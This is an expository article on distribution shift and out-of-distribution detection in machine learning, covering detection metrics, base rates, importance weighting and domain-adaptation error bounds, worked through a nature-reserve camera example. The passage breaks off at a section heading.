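# Distribution shift and out-of-distribution detection: how machine learning research handles inputs unlike its training data

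## What counts as an input unlike the training data, and how detection is scored

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model learned from and the data it receives in use. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of identifying individual inputs that come from outside the training distribution, so that a system can decline to answer or call in a person. The two subjects developed largely separately. A statistics paper named one form of shift, covariate shift, in 2000. The term "out-of-distribution detection" emerged only in 2017, according to Yang, Zhou and colleagues' survey of the field, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021).

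A hypothetical example helps distinguish the terms. A nature reserve trains a classifier on 50,000 visitors' photographs of red deer, sika deer, foxes and badgers, nearly all taken in daytime. It then connects the classifier to automatic cameras in the woods.

### The assumption behind a test score

Before using the classifier, its developers hold back some labelled photographs, train on the rest and measure the error rate on the held-back part. Each photograph x and its correct label y come from a distribution P(x, y), and the measured error rate estimates the classifier's average error under P. With 10,000 held-back photographs, Hoeffding's inequality puts the estimate within about 1.4 percentage points of the true average, with 95% confidence. This bound applies only if every photograph, including future ones, is drawn independently from P. In *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009),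 Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues observe that textbook methods make this assumption but that it rarely holds in practice.

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the training distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. When researchers compare two whole datasets, the source is the distribution that supplied the labelled training data, and the target is the distribution on which the model has to work.

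Suppose the classifier errs on 1% of daytime photographs and half of night ones. If 2% of the visitors' photographs were taken at night, its test error is about 2%. The woodland cameras take 60% of their pictures at night, so the same classifier errs on about 30% of them. The test error was correct for the visitors' photographs, but it doesn't predict the error on the woodland cameras' pictures because far more of those are taken at night.

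The problem is worse when the target contains inputs that P never produces. Two classifiers can agree on every photograph P can generate and disagree on all others, where one may be always right and the other always wrong. No test set from P, however large, can distinguish them, so a low test error is compatible with any error rate on those other inputs. A classifier may also report high confidence on such inputs. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained to recognize handwritten digits, and it classified the noise as digits with an average confidence of 91%.

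### How the data can change

| Type of shift | What changes | What stays the same | At the reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each input occurs | The right label for each input | More night photographs; a fox at night is still a fox |
| Label shift | How often each class occurs | What the members of each class look like | Sika deer multiply until they fill most photographs |
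| Concept shift | The right label for a given input | How often each input occurs | Zoologists revise the rule for hybrids, and some "red deer" become sika |
| Semantic shift | The set of classes itself | The classifier's list of possible answers | A raccoon dog, which is none of the four, walks past |

Label shift changes P(y | x), the probability of each label given the input, so a method that relies on P(y | x) staying fixed will make errors. Suppose a blurred photograph of a deer could equally well show a red deer or a sika. The odds are even if the two species are equally common, but nine to one in favour of sika if sika outnumber red deer nine to one.

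Researchers use the names in the table inconsistently. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found one published definition of covariate shift that requires P(y | x) to change, whereas the usual definition requires it to stay the same. They proposed to reserve "covariate shift" for problems in which the input causes the label, and "label shift" (their "prior probability shift") for those in which the label causes the input. An animal causes its photograph, so under their scheme a larger share of night photographs for each species would count as concept shift. The table follows Yang and colleagues in omitting this causal condition. Yang and colleagues also call the arrival of new classes "semantic (label) shift", which can be confused with a change in class frequencies.

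Real shifts combine different kinds of change. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside the case where P(x) and P(y | x) change together, partly because they thought it rarer and partly because they considered it "impossible to solve". Most of the theory that follows relies on assuming that some part of the distribution does not change.

### Rare inputs and inputs outside the support

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives any probability. A fox with a white coat is rare, but a visitor might photograph one, so it lies inside the support of the reserve's training distribution. The woodland cameras sometimes switch to infrared at night, and those frames lie outside the support because no visitor's camera records infrared.

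This matters a great deal for correction methods. One approach from the 2000s reweights the training photographs by how much more common each kind is in use than in training. It can give a photograph of a white fox more influence if the data contain one, but it cannot help with infrared photographs because the data contain none.

A training set does not reveal every input that the training distribution can produce. If white foxes make up one photograph in 100,000, a set of 50,000 has about a 61% chance of containing none. An input's absence from the training data is therefore weak evidence that it is impossible under the training distribution. The term "deployment tail" refers to the rare inputs met in use that the training data represent poorly or not at all.

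Being OOD is also a weaker condition than lying outside the support. The thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes the danger in terms of inputs outside the support, whereas Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, require only two different distributions. In their set-up, each image comes from either P or another distribution Q, and the detector has to guess which. If both distributions can produce the same image, such as a fox at dusk photographed by either a visitor or a woodland camera, no detector guesses right every time.

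### Generalisation and detection

A system can handle unfamiliar inputs by predicting well anyway (generalisation) or by noticing them and abstaining (detection). The reserve wants the fox at night to be labelled "fox", but none of the classifier's labels is correct for the raccoon dog, so only abstaining helps. A separate literature covers classifiers that must recognise unknown classes.

Many inputs fall between these, such as an infrared photo of a fox, which a system could either flag or name. Yang and colleagues suggest defining OOD inputs as those to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize", so the boundary depends partly on what the people who run the system decide. Yang and colleagues expect an ordinary image classifier to cope with a change of style, but accept that a medical one may reject anything that deviates from its training data. The system's specification therefore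 determines whether a detector that flags every infrared fox is succeeding or raising false alarms.

Published definitions are inconsistent about whether an input must belong to a new class to count as out-of-distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) first defines the task as finding samples outside the training categories, then a few pages later extends it to any data that differ from the training distribution, whether or not the class is new. The survey defines the related tasks more clearly. In selective classification, a model abstains on in-distribution (ID) inputs it is unsure about, while misclassification detection looks for the model's errors on ID inputs. If badgers are a training class, either task suits an image of a badger half hidden by fog, because the image is hard to classify but not novel.

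### Scores and thresholds

A detector gives each input a detection score. Here, a higher score means the input is more like the training data. The classifier's confidence in its top class can be used as the score. The system accepts inputs that score above a threshold and flags the rest.

Lowering the threshold makes the detector accept more inputs, both ID and OOD. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted, over all thresholds. The area under it, AUROC, equals the chance that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5. If three ID photographs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two OOD photographs score 0.6 and 0.3, then the ID photograph scores higher in five of the six pairs, and AUROC is 0.83.

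FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the system accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. Developers can set this threshold using ID data alone, but the resulting FPR95 depends on which OOD inputs they test. Near-OOD inputs, such as a photograph of a raccoon dog, closely resemble the training data and are usually harder to detect than far-OOD inputs, such as a photograph of a parked lorry.

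Readers have to check whether a paper treats outliers or ordinary inputs as the positive class. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) uses outliers, so its false positives are ordinary inputs wrongly flagged, counted when the detector catches a fixed share of the outliers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) describes both conventions, and figures calculated under one are not comparable with figures calculated under the other.

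A detector can have a high AUROC and a poor FPR95. Liang and colleagues tested Hendrycks and Gimpel's confidence score on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using crops from another image collection as outliers. AUROC was 95.3%, which rates as "excellent" on a rough scale that Hendrycks and Gimpel call debatable. FPR95 was 34.7%, meaning that the detector accepted more than a third of the outliers as in-distribution.

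AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores. If every ordinary input scored 0.501 and every novel one 0.499, AUROC would be perfect, but a small drift in the scores would make a fixed threshold unreliable. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, criticise AUROC for ignoring the threshold and propose a measure that penalises poor separation between the two groups.

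A threshold set to accept 95% of in-distribution (ID) inputs can miss that target under label shift alone, when only the proportions of the classes change. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that a single threshold rejects different shares of different ID classes. Suppose it rejects 2% of foxes and 8% of badgers. With equal numbers of each, the false-alarm rate is 5%. If badgers come to make up nine-tenths of the photographs, the rate rises to 7.4%, even though no new species has appeared.

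### The base rate

Suppose the woodland cameras send in 1,000,000 photographs, of which 1,000 show something novel. The threshold accepts 95% of ordinary inputs, and FPR95 is 10%, a respectable result on many benchmarks. The detector catches 900 of the novel photographs, but it also flags 5% of the 999,000 ordinary ones, which makes 49,950 false alarms. About 1.8% of the 50,850 alarms are real.

Someone has to open about 56 flagged photographs to find each novel one, compared with about 1,000 if they picked photographs at random. For half of the flagged photographs to be novel, with the same 900 detected, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%.

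The general formula, with π for the share of novel inputs, is

precision = π × (share of novel inputs flagged) / [π × (share of novel inputs flagged) + (1 − π) × (share of ordinary inputs flagged)].

AUROC does not depend on π, because it compares one ordinary input with one novel input regardless of how rare novel inputs are. It therefore stays the same when they become rarer, while precision falls sharply. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* uses one outlier for every five ordinary inputs in its experiments. At that ratio, the reserve's detector would have a precision of 78%, compared with 1.8% in the woods.

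Security researchers have long known about the base-rate problem. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, traces it to a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson on detecting network intrusions, and complains that the field still has no clear idea how low a false-alarm rate needs to be. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) gives a more recent example, comparing a single detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble of several. If 1% of images are synthetic, 57% of the single detector's alarms are correct, compared with only 13% of the ensemble's, because the ensemble's false-positive rate is 9.4 times as high. The paper notes that this reverses the practical interpretation of its main results.

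One proposed remedy is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which plots precision against the share of positives caught. Hendrycks and Gimpel report it because they consider AUROC "not ideal" when the two groups differ greatly in size, and Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue for it on imbalanced data generally. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the general claim. They prove that correcting any misordered pair of neighbouring scores raises AUROC by the same amount, while AUPR rises more when the corrected pair is among the highest scores. They argue that the choice of metric depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, and that class imbalance does not settle it.

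The dispute is less relevant to someone about to deploy a detector. AUPR depends on the share of outliers in the test set, which is no guide to their share in deployment. The more useful figure is precision at the chosen threshold, calculated for the real base rate of outliers, but with novel inputs that rate may not be known beforehand.

### Anticipated and unanticipated novelty

All of these measures require someone to choose a set of outliers. Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images from each of their outlier collections, used them to pick their detector's settings, and tested it on the remaining images from the same collection. This tests the detector on anticipated novelty, meaning the kinds of novelty that people used in designing, tuning or testing it. Any other kind is unanticipated. They also report that the choice of outliers for tuning appeared to make little difference, but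 they showed this only for the collections they tried.

Strictly, nobody can test a detector on unanticipated novelty, because whoever runs the test must already have thought of it. The closest substitute is for other people to test a finished detector on a kind of outlier that played no part in its development. Such a test is informative only once, because after publication the designers of later detectors know about those outliers too. Whether outliers count as a new kind is a matter of judgement. For example, a second collection of landscape photographs is hardly a new kind for a detector whose designers tuned it on the first.

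Two questions therefore apply to every method. The first is what its users must know in advance about the new inputs, such as examples of them, their frequency, or at least which features of the data stay fixed. The second is whether anyone tested the method on a kind of novelty that its designers had not used.

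## 2000–2010: Reweighting the training data when the inputs change

When night photographs are rarer in the training data than in use, developers can give each one more weight during training. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) introduced the term "covariate shift" for this kind of mismatch and analysed the weighting remedy. Much of the following decade's research was on how to find the right weights.

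### Weighting by the density ratio

Let p_source(x) and p_target(x) be the probability densities of input x in the two distributions. The importance weight of x is their ratio, w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x). Let L(x, y) be the model's loss on an example, such as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. Averaging the weighted loss over the source gives

E_source[w(x) L(x, y)] = Σ p_source(x) P(y | x) × [p_target(x) / p_source(x)] × L(x, y)

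= Σ p_target(x) P(y | x) L(x, y) = E_target[L(x, y)].

Labelled source data therefore give an unbiased estimate of the target loss without any target labels. The derivation relies on the covariate-shift assumption that P(y | x) is the same in both distributions. It also divides by p_source(x), which must therefore be positive for every input that can occur in the target distribution. This is called the overlap condition.

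At the reserve, night photographs make up 2% of the source and 60% of the target. If the two sets differ in no other way, each night photograph has a weight of 0.60/0.02 = 30, and each daytime one 0.40/0.98, or about 0.41. The classifier gets 50% of night photographs and 1% of daytime ones wrong, so its weighted error on the visitors' photographs is 0.02 × 30 × 50% + 0.98 × 0.41 × 1%, or about 30%, which matches its error rate in the woods.

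Developers can also train on the weighted loss, but this doesn't always change the result. Suppose the true relation is y = x². The best straight line for inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a slope of 1, and the best line for inputs spread evenly between 2 and 3 has a slope of 5. If most source inputs lie between 0 and 1 and all target inputs lie between 2 and 3, the fitted line depends on whether the developers weight the loss. If they fit a parabola instead, weighted and unweighted training both converge on y = x² as the amount of data grows.

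Shimodaira argued that weighting matters for consistency, meaning convergence on the best available model, only when the model is misspecified. A misspecified model cannot express the true relation under any setting of its parameters. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller assume that models used in practice are always misspecified to some degree in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* (2007).

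A correct model still needs informative data. *Lecture 3* (Feng and Tian, 2024), part of a short course on transfer learning, presents a theorem by Ge and colleagues on unweighted maximum likelihood with a correct model. The bound on the extra target loss is inversely proportional to the number of source examples, but it grows if the target depends on parameters that the source data carry little information about. If nearly all the training photographs are equally bright, for example, even the correct model will estimate the effect of brightness poorly.

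### Estimating the weights

Developers rarely know either density. They could estimate both and divide, but density estimation is hard when inputs have many dimensions, and a small error in the denominator can become a large error in the ratio. The ratio may also be much simpler than the densities. If the two sets of photographs differ only in brightness, the weight depends on brightness alone, so developers don't need to model anything else in the photographs.

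Huang and colleagues' kernel mean matching, from 2006, finds the weights directly. It looks for weights on the source inputs that make their weighted average match the average of the target inputs. Matching the plain averages would leave many differences undetected, so the method first maps each input x to a long, usually infinite, list of features Φ(x). It then minimises

‖(1/n_source) Σ w_i Φ(x_i) − (1/n_target) Σ Φ(x_j)‖²,

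where the first sum runs over source inputs and the second over target inputs. Each weight must lie between 0 and a cap B, and the weights must average close to 1. A kernel function, which measures the similarity of two inputs, replaces all calculations with Φ, so a computer only has to solve a quadratic optimisation problem over pairwise similarities. Feng and Tian's lecture explains why this works: with a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, two different distributions never have the same average features.

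The method gives weights only at the training inputs, which makes it hard to choose the kernel's width by testing on held-out data. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues, in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift*, proposed an alternative that they called KLIEP. They model the weight as a function, ŵ(x) = Σ α_k K(x, c_k), a sum of Gaussian bumps centred on target inputs c_k with non-negative heights α_k. Multiplying ŵ(x) by p_source(x) gives an estimate of the target density. KLIEP picks the heights that minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between two distributions, from the true target density to this estimate. After dropping a term that does not depend on the heights, the problem becomes

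maximise Σ log ŵ(x_j) over target inputs, with ŵ averaging 1 over source inputs.

The objective contains neither density, and any local maximum is also global. Because the estimated weight function ŵ can be evaluated at any input, developers can choose the width of the bumps by fitting ŵ on some of the target inputs and scoring it on the rest.

Sugiyama and colleagues tested KLIEP on nine benchmark datasets with 7 to 21 input dimensions, using 100 labelled source examples each time. With the unweighted error set to 1.00, KLIEP's average error was 0.94. Using weights from two separate density estimates gave an average error of 1.07, worse than no weighting. Kernel mean matching gave average errors between 0.98 and 1.20, depending on the kernel width.

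A 6% improvement is modest, and the test was favourable. The researchers created the shift by making inputs with a low value of one randomly chosen feature less likely to enter the target set. They drew the source examples evenly from the remaining examples, so the source covered the target's whole range.

### Effective sample size

An unbiased estimate can still be too noisy to use, because a few examples may carry most of the weight. When the loss is unrelated to the weights, n weighted source examples give about as much precision as n / E_source[w²] examples from the target, a number called the effective sample size. At the reserve, the mean squared weight is about 18.2, so 50,000 visitors' photographs give about as much precision as 2,750 from the woods.

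A simple example shows how quickly the number can fall. Suppose the source is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the target is a normal distribution with mean m and the same variance. The weight is then w(x) = exp(mx − m²/2), and its square is exp(2mx − m²). Since the average of exp(2mx) over the source is exp(2m²), the mean squared weight is exp(m²).

| Shift m | Mean squared weight | What 10,000 source examples are worth | Source examples expected above m, where half the target lies |
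|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 3,679 | 1,587 |
| 2 | 54.6 | 183 | 228 |
| 3 | 8,103 | 1 | 13 |

Many small shifts have the same effect as one large shift. If an input has 100 independent features and each shifts by only 0.3 standard deviations, the mean squared weight is exp(100 × 0.09) = exp(9), the same as for a single feature that shifts by 3 standard deviations.

Developers also cannot rely on their sample to reveal the problem. At m = 3, nearly all of the mean squared weight comes from inputs near x = 6, and 10,000 draws from the source will almost certainly include none of these. The average squared weight in the sample will therefore usually be far below 8,103, making the data look more useful than they are.

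Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, proved that the mean squared weight governs how well the method can learn. They write it as d₂, the exponential of a quantity called the Rényi divergence. Suppose that no weight exceeds M, that losses lie between 0 and 1, and that a learner chooses from a finite set H of models using m source examples (here m counts examples). With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in H satisfies

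target loss ≤ weighted source loss + 2M(log|H| + log(1/δ)) / (3m) + √[2d₂(log|H| + log(1/δ)) / m].

The last term depends on m/d₂, the effective sample size. They also prove a lower bound: under mild conditions, including that H contains a model that is always wrong, the weighted loss of some model in H differs from its target loss by at least √[(d₂ − 1)/(4m)] with a fixed positive probability. A better proof therefore could not remove the dependence on d₂, because it comes from the method itself.

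Weights often have no maximum, as in the normal example above. Cortes and colleagues show that learning is still possible if d₂ is finite, although their guaranteed error then shrinks like m^(−3/8) instead of m^(−1/2). For two normal distributions, d₂ is finite only if the source's standard deviation is more than about 71% of the target's. In their two-dimensional experiment with mixtures of normal distributions, importance weighting worked well when the source's standard deviation was 75% of the target's. At 30%, the error was still close to 50% after 5,000 examples. A narrow source produces few inputs far from its centre, and those few receive very large weights.

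### Milder weights and weighted validation

Practitioners often cap the largest weights to reduce noise. When Cortes and colleagues capped the top 1% in the experiment with ratio 0.75, performance got worse. They expect capping to help less when the large weights are correct than when they come from estimation errors. A correct large weight belongs to an input that is common in the target and rare in the source, so capping it discards information about the inputs the weighting was meant to emphasize. Averaging the weights within groups of similar size worked better in the same experiment.

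Another option is to raise every weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. Setting λ = 0 ignores the shift, λ = 1 applies the full correction, and values in between trade bias against noise. Developers usually choose such a setting by cross-validation, repeatedly training on part of the data and measuring the error on the rest. Under covariate shift, this measures the error on the training distribution instead of the distribution where the model will be used.

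Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller therefore multiply each held-out loss by its importance weight. They prove that, when the weights are known, the leave-one-out version is an unbiased estimate of the target loss of a model trained on one fewer example. The proof uses the same two-line derivation, so the result holds for any loss function and any learning method.

In one simulation, they fitted a straight line to a curve, using 150 source examples centred on 1 and a target distribution centred on 2. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average target error was 0.356 when they chose λ by ordinary cross-validation and 0.077 when they used the weighted version. Choosing λ with knowledge of the true target error would have given 0.069. They report similar results when they estimated the densities, but this problem had only one input dimension.

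### Deep networks

Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, argue that developers still need weighting even if it matters only for misspecified models and a sufficiently flexible model could fit anything. They write that very flexible models are too variable, so developers must still choose a suitable complexity, and that choice requires weighted cross-validation. Deep networks made the issue pressing, because they can often fit every training example perfectly and still predict well.

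In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to separate cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images the networks labelled as dogs. After enough passes through the data, the effect disappeared for most weight ratios. Networks trained with different weights also eventually gave individual images the same label about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point.

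The likely reason is that once a network classifies every training example correctly, there are no errors left to trade off against each other. Earlier theory had proved a version of this for linear networks on separable data, where training converges to the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. The weights do not change this boundary, which depends on where the examples lie. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) adds that, in linear models on such data, the weights affect how fast training converges.

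Byrd and Lipton's unregularised networks still needed correction after the weights on the training examples stopped working. They generally reached only 80–85% accuracy on test images, so a perfect fit to the training data did not mean that they had found the true relation.

Byrd and Lipton found that part of the weights' effect was preserved by L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, and by batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not preserve it. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) points out that how much of the effect remains depends on settings unrelated to the weights. Stopping training early also preserves the effect. With BERT, a language model that developers usually fine-tune for three or four passes, Byrd and Lipton needed more than 100 passes before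 the results for the most extreme weights settled.

Byrd and Lipton's experiments weighted examples by class, as a correction for label shift would, and did not test density ratios of inputs. In *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, Vo (2025) repeated the class-weighting experiment on a smaller scale and again saw the effect of weighting fade. Vo also tested covariate shift by merging cats and dogs into "animal" and cars and trucks into "vehicle" and changing the mix within each, and reported negligible gains from weighting. But all the networks, including one trained without any shift, scored about 50% on this two-class task, which is no better than chance, so the result provides almost no evidence about weighting. Whether Byrd and Lipton's finding extends to density ratios remains open on this evidence.

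### Inputs that the source rarely or never produces

The reserve's infrared frames break the overlap condition, because calculating their weight would require dividing by zero. Feng and Tian call an infinite ratio "not fixable in general". Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller describe their problem as "weak" extrapolation, meaning prediction where training examples are few rather than absent.

Suppose a fifth of the woodland pictures are infrared, the source has no infrared pictures, and the classifier gets 90% of them wrong. These errors add 18 percentage points to its target error but don't appear in the weighted source error. The true ratios would average only 0.8 over the source, which could serve as a warning. But KLIEP forces its weights to average 1, and kernel mean matching keeps them close to 1, so both methods give the missing fifth of the weight to other photographs, and the average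 no longer reveals the gap.

Rare inputs cause problems even when the overlap condition holds. White foxes, at one in 100,000 of the visitors' photographs, have only a 39% chance of appearing in the training set. Suppose they make up one in 1,000 of the woodland pictures, and the developers use 1,000 of those pictures to estimate the weights. That sample has a 63% chance of including a white fox. Both sets include one only about a quarter of the time. Otherwise, the developers lack an example to reweight, direct evidence that it needs more weight, or both. Even when both sets include a white fox, the classifier's estimated error on white foxes will probably depend on a single labelled photograph whose correct weight is 100.

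Reweighting requires a sample of the new inputs in advance. Nobody has to label them or say how they differ from the old ones, so the method can correct for a change its designers never imagined, provided the change appears in the sample and the source data covers it. Feng and Tian state that with labelled source data and no target data, the problem has no general solution. If the reserve installs a new model of camera after its developers have estimated the weights, the weights don't reflect the new pictures, and the estimated error does not change.

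## 2006–2019: Error bounds for a new domain, and what cannot be guaranteed

Importance weighting fails on inputs that the source never produces, such as the reserve's infrared frames. Other theorists dropped the overlap condition and looked for an upper limit on a classifier's error in a new domain. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2006) presented such a limit, and *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gave it the form that most later work uses. The limit is the sum of three terms, only two of which developers can estimate without target labels.

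### The bound

Suppose the reserve only wants to know whether a photograph shows a deer. Let H be the set of classifiers its developers are willing to consider, such as all networks of a certain design. Then every classifier h in H satisfies

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ d_HΔH + λ.

The middle term measures the difference between the two sets of inputs. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. Half of d_HΔH, the HΔH-divergence, is the largest gap between these two fractions for any pair in H. HΔH is shorthand for the sets of inputs on which two classifiers in H disagree.

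The last term, λ, is the smallest total of source error and target error that a single classifier in H can achieve. It is small only if one classifier works well in both domains. (It has no connection with the exponent λ that softens importance weights.)

The proof compares h with h*, the classifier that achieves this smallest total. Wherever h is wrong about a target input, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. Therefore

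target error of h ≤ target error of h* + target disagreement between h and h*

≤ target error of h* + source disagreement between h and h* + ½ d_HΔH

≤ target error of h* + source error of h* + source error of h + ½ d_HΔH.

The second line follows from the definition of the divergence. The third holds because two classifiers can disagree about a source input only if one of them is wrong. The first two terms of the last line add up to λ.

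Suppose 2% of the visitors' photographs and 60% of the woodland ones were taken at night, the two sets differ in no other way, and two classifiers in H disagree on exactly the night photographs. Half the divergence is then 0.58, so with a source error of 2%, the bound on target error is 60% plus λ. The classifier in the earlier example was wrong on about 30% of woodland photographs, so the bound is correct but at least twice the actual error.

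Infrared pictures require infinite importance weights, but their effect on the divergence is limited. If they make up a fifth of the woodland pictures, they add at most 0.2 to half the divergence. Ben-David and colleagues point out that inputs outside the source's support make the divergence large only if classifiers in H disagree about them. The remaining risk is λ, which is large if no single classifier in H is accurate on both daylight and infrared pictures.

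### Estimating the divergence

Developers can estimate the divergence by training a classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs, using equal numbers of each. If the best classifier has error rate e, the estimate is 2(1 − 2e), which is 0 when the classifier does no better than guessing and 2 when it separates the domains perfectly.

Strictly, the search should find the classifier in HΔH with the lowest error, which is computationally infeasible even for linear classifiers. The 2010 paper instead trains an ordinary linear classifier. This can only underestimate the divergence, so a bound calculated from it is no longer a guaranteed upper limit.

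In 2006, Ben-David and colleagues used such estimates to compare three ways of representing text. The task was to label words by part of speech, with labelled sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* as the source and biomedical abstracts as the target.

| Representation | Loss on labelled source text | Estimated divergence (0 to 2) | Tagging error on target text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 3 million features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
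| 200 random combinations of them | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| 200 combinations chosen by structural correspondence learning | 0.070 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

Structural correspondence learning picks out "pivot" features that are common in both domains and represents other features by how often they occur alongside the pivots. It gave the lowest target error, with low values for both measurable terms of the bound. Random combinations of features made the domains almost as hard to tell apart but discarded information needed for tagging. The size of the divergence was a poor guide to the size of the error. Structural correspondence learning cut the estimated divergence from 1.80 to 0.21, but it cut the tagging error by less than four percentage points.

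The 2010 paper applied the theory to classifying Amazon reviews as positive or negative. Clothing reviews were the target, and reviews of other products were the sources. Sources easier to tell apart from the clothing reviews gave higher target errors, as the theory predicts. But for books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well above one half, so the bound did not rule out an error worse than guessing.

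Sampling error makes the figures worse. With m unlabelled inputs from each domain, the theorem adds

4√[(2V log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m],

where the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. V is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. The review classifiers used 1,600 words and word pairs, which makes V 1,601. With 5,000 unlabelled reviews from each domain and δ = 0.05, the added term is about 9.7, although no error rate can exceed 1. Bringing it down to 0.1 would take about 98 million reviews from each domain. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that they had far too little data for meaningful numbers, and they used the theory to predict which changes would help or hurt.

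### Why λ needs target labels

Calculating λ requires target labels, because λ includes the error of h* on the target data. As the 2010 paper notes, developers with enough labels to estimate λ accurately could train on the target data directly. The paper treats λ as negligible for the Amazon reviews because one rule, which counts words of praise and complaint, should work for every product. This is plausible, but the people who made that judgement already knew what both the source and target reviews looked like.

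Checking one finished classifier takes less work than estimating λ. If the reserve's staff label 1,000 random woodland photographs, they can measure the classifier's target error to within about 4.3 percentage points with 95% confidence, so they don't need the bound.

Enough labelled target data can make the source data redundant. Ben-David and colleagues analyse training on a weighted mixture of source and target data. For values similar to those in the review experiment, according to their theory, it is best to ignore the source data entirely once there are about 3,130 labelled target examples, however many source examples are available.

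### Odd and even points

The bound applies to any classifier in H, even one chosen without any target data, so it left open whether an algorithm could use the unlabelled target inputs to avoid depending on λ or the divergence. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no algorithm can do so in general, even under covariate shift.

Their first example uses twelve evenly spaced points on a line, numbered 0 to 11. The source consists of the six odd-numbered points, all with label 0. The target consists of the six even-numbered points, all with label 1. H contains the threshold classifiers, which give label 1 to everything left of some position and label 0 to the rest.

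Two threshold classifiers disagree on an interval. Since odd and even points alternate, any interval contains at most one more of one kind than of the other. The largest gap in probability is therefore 1/6, which is half the HΔH-divergence. With enough points on each side, the gap can be made arbitrarily small.

A threshold between points 0 and 1 gets every source point right and five of the six target points wrong. Moving it right past a source point and the next target point adds one source error and removes one target error, so the total never falls below five, and λ is 5/6. A classifier with no source errors must have its threshold left of point 1, so it is wrong on at least five of the six target points. If the threshold is also left of point 0, the classifier is wrong on all six, and the bound is exact, since 0 + 1/6 + 5/6 = 1.

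Covariate shift holds because no point has two different labels, but the assumption doesn't help, because only the odd points have source labels. The example violates the overlap condition, but Ben-David and colleagues note that giving every missing point a very small probability would fix this without changing the outcome. A sample of ordinary size would almost certainly contain none of the added points.

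### When reweighting helps and when it ruins the result

The same paper describes two nearly identical tasks on which reweighting has opposite effects. In both, source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their label is 1, except between 0.7 and 0.9, where it is 0. Target inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1, and H again contains the threshold classifiers.

Without weights, the best threshold is 0.7. It mislabels only the last tenth of the source, but it gives label 0 to every target input. Reweighting moves all the weight to source inputs between 0.9 and 1, whose label is 1. The best threshold is then 1, which gives every target input label 1.

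| | Task A: all target labels are 1 | Task B: all target labels are 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Target error without weights | 100% | 0% |
| Target error with weights | 0% | 100% |
| Half the HΔH-divergence | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| λ | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Task B breaks the covariate-shift assumption that reweighting relies on, since inputs above 0.9 have label 1 in the source and 0 in the target. Ben-David and colleagues avoid this in the proof of their first theorem by replacing the last tenth of the line with alternating points, with the odd ones in the source and the even ones in the target. No input then has two labels, so covariate shift holds in both tasks. True density ratios no longer exist, but a method that matches the probabilities of intervals, as Mansour and colleagues proposed in 2009, still gives the weight to the neighbouring odd points. As before, it succeeds in one task and fails in the other.

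Every other algorithm also fails on this construction. The learner receives the same labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs in both tasks. Whatever classifier it produces is wrong on each target input in exactly one task, so the two error rates add up to 1 and at least one is 50% or more. Therefore, for any learner and any sample sizes, some labelling of the target makes the error at least 50% with probability at least one half.

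Two theorems proved this way show that covariate shift does not guarantee success if either the divergence or λ is large, even when the other is small. When both are small, the 2006 bound guarantees success whether or not covariate shift holds.

### Sample sizes when the domains overlap

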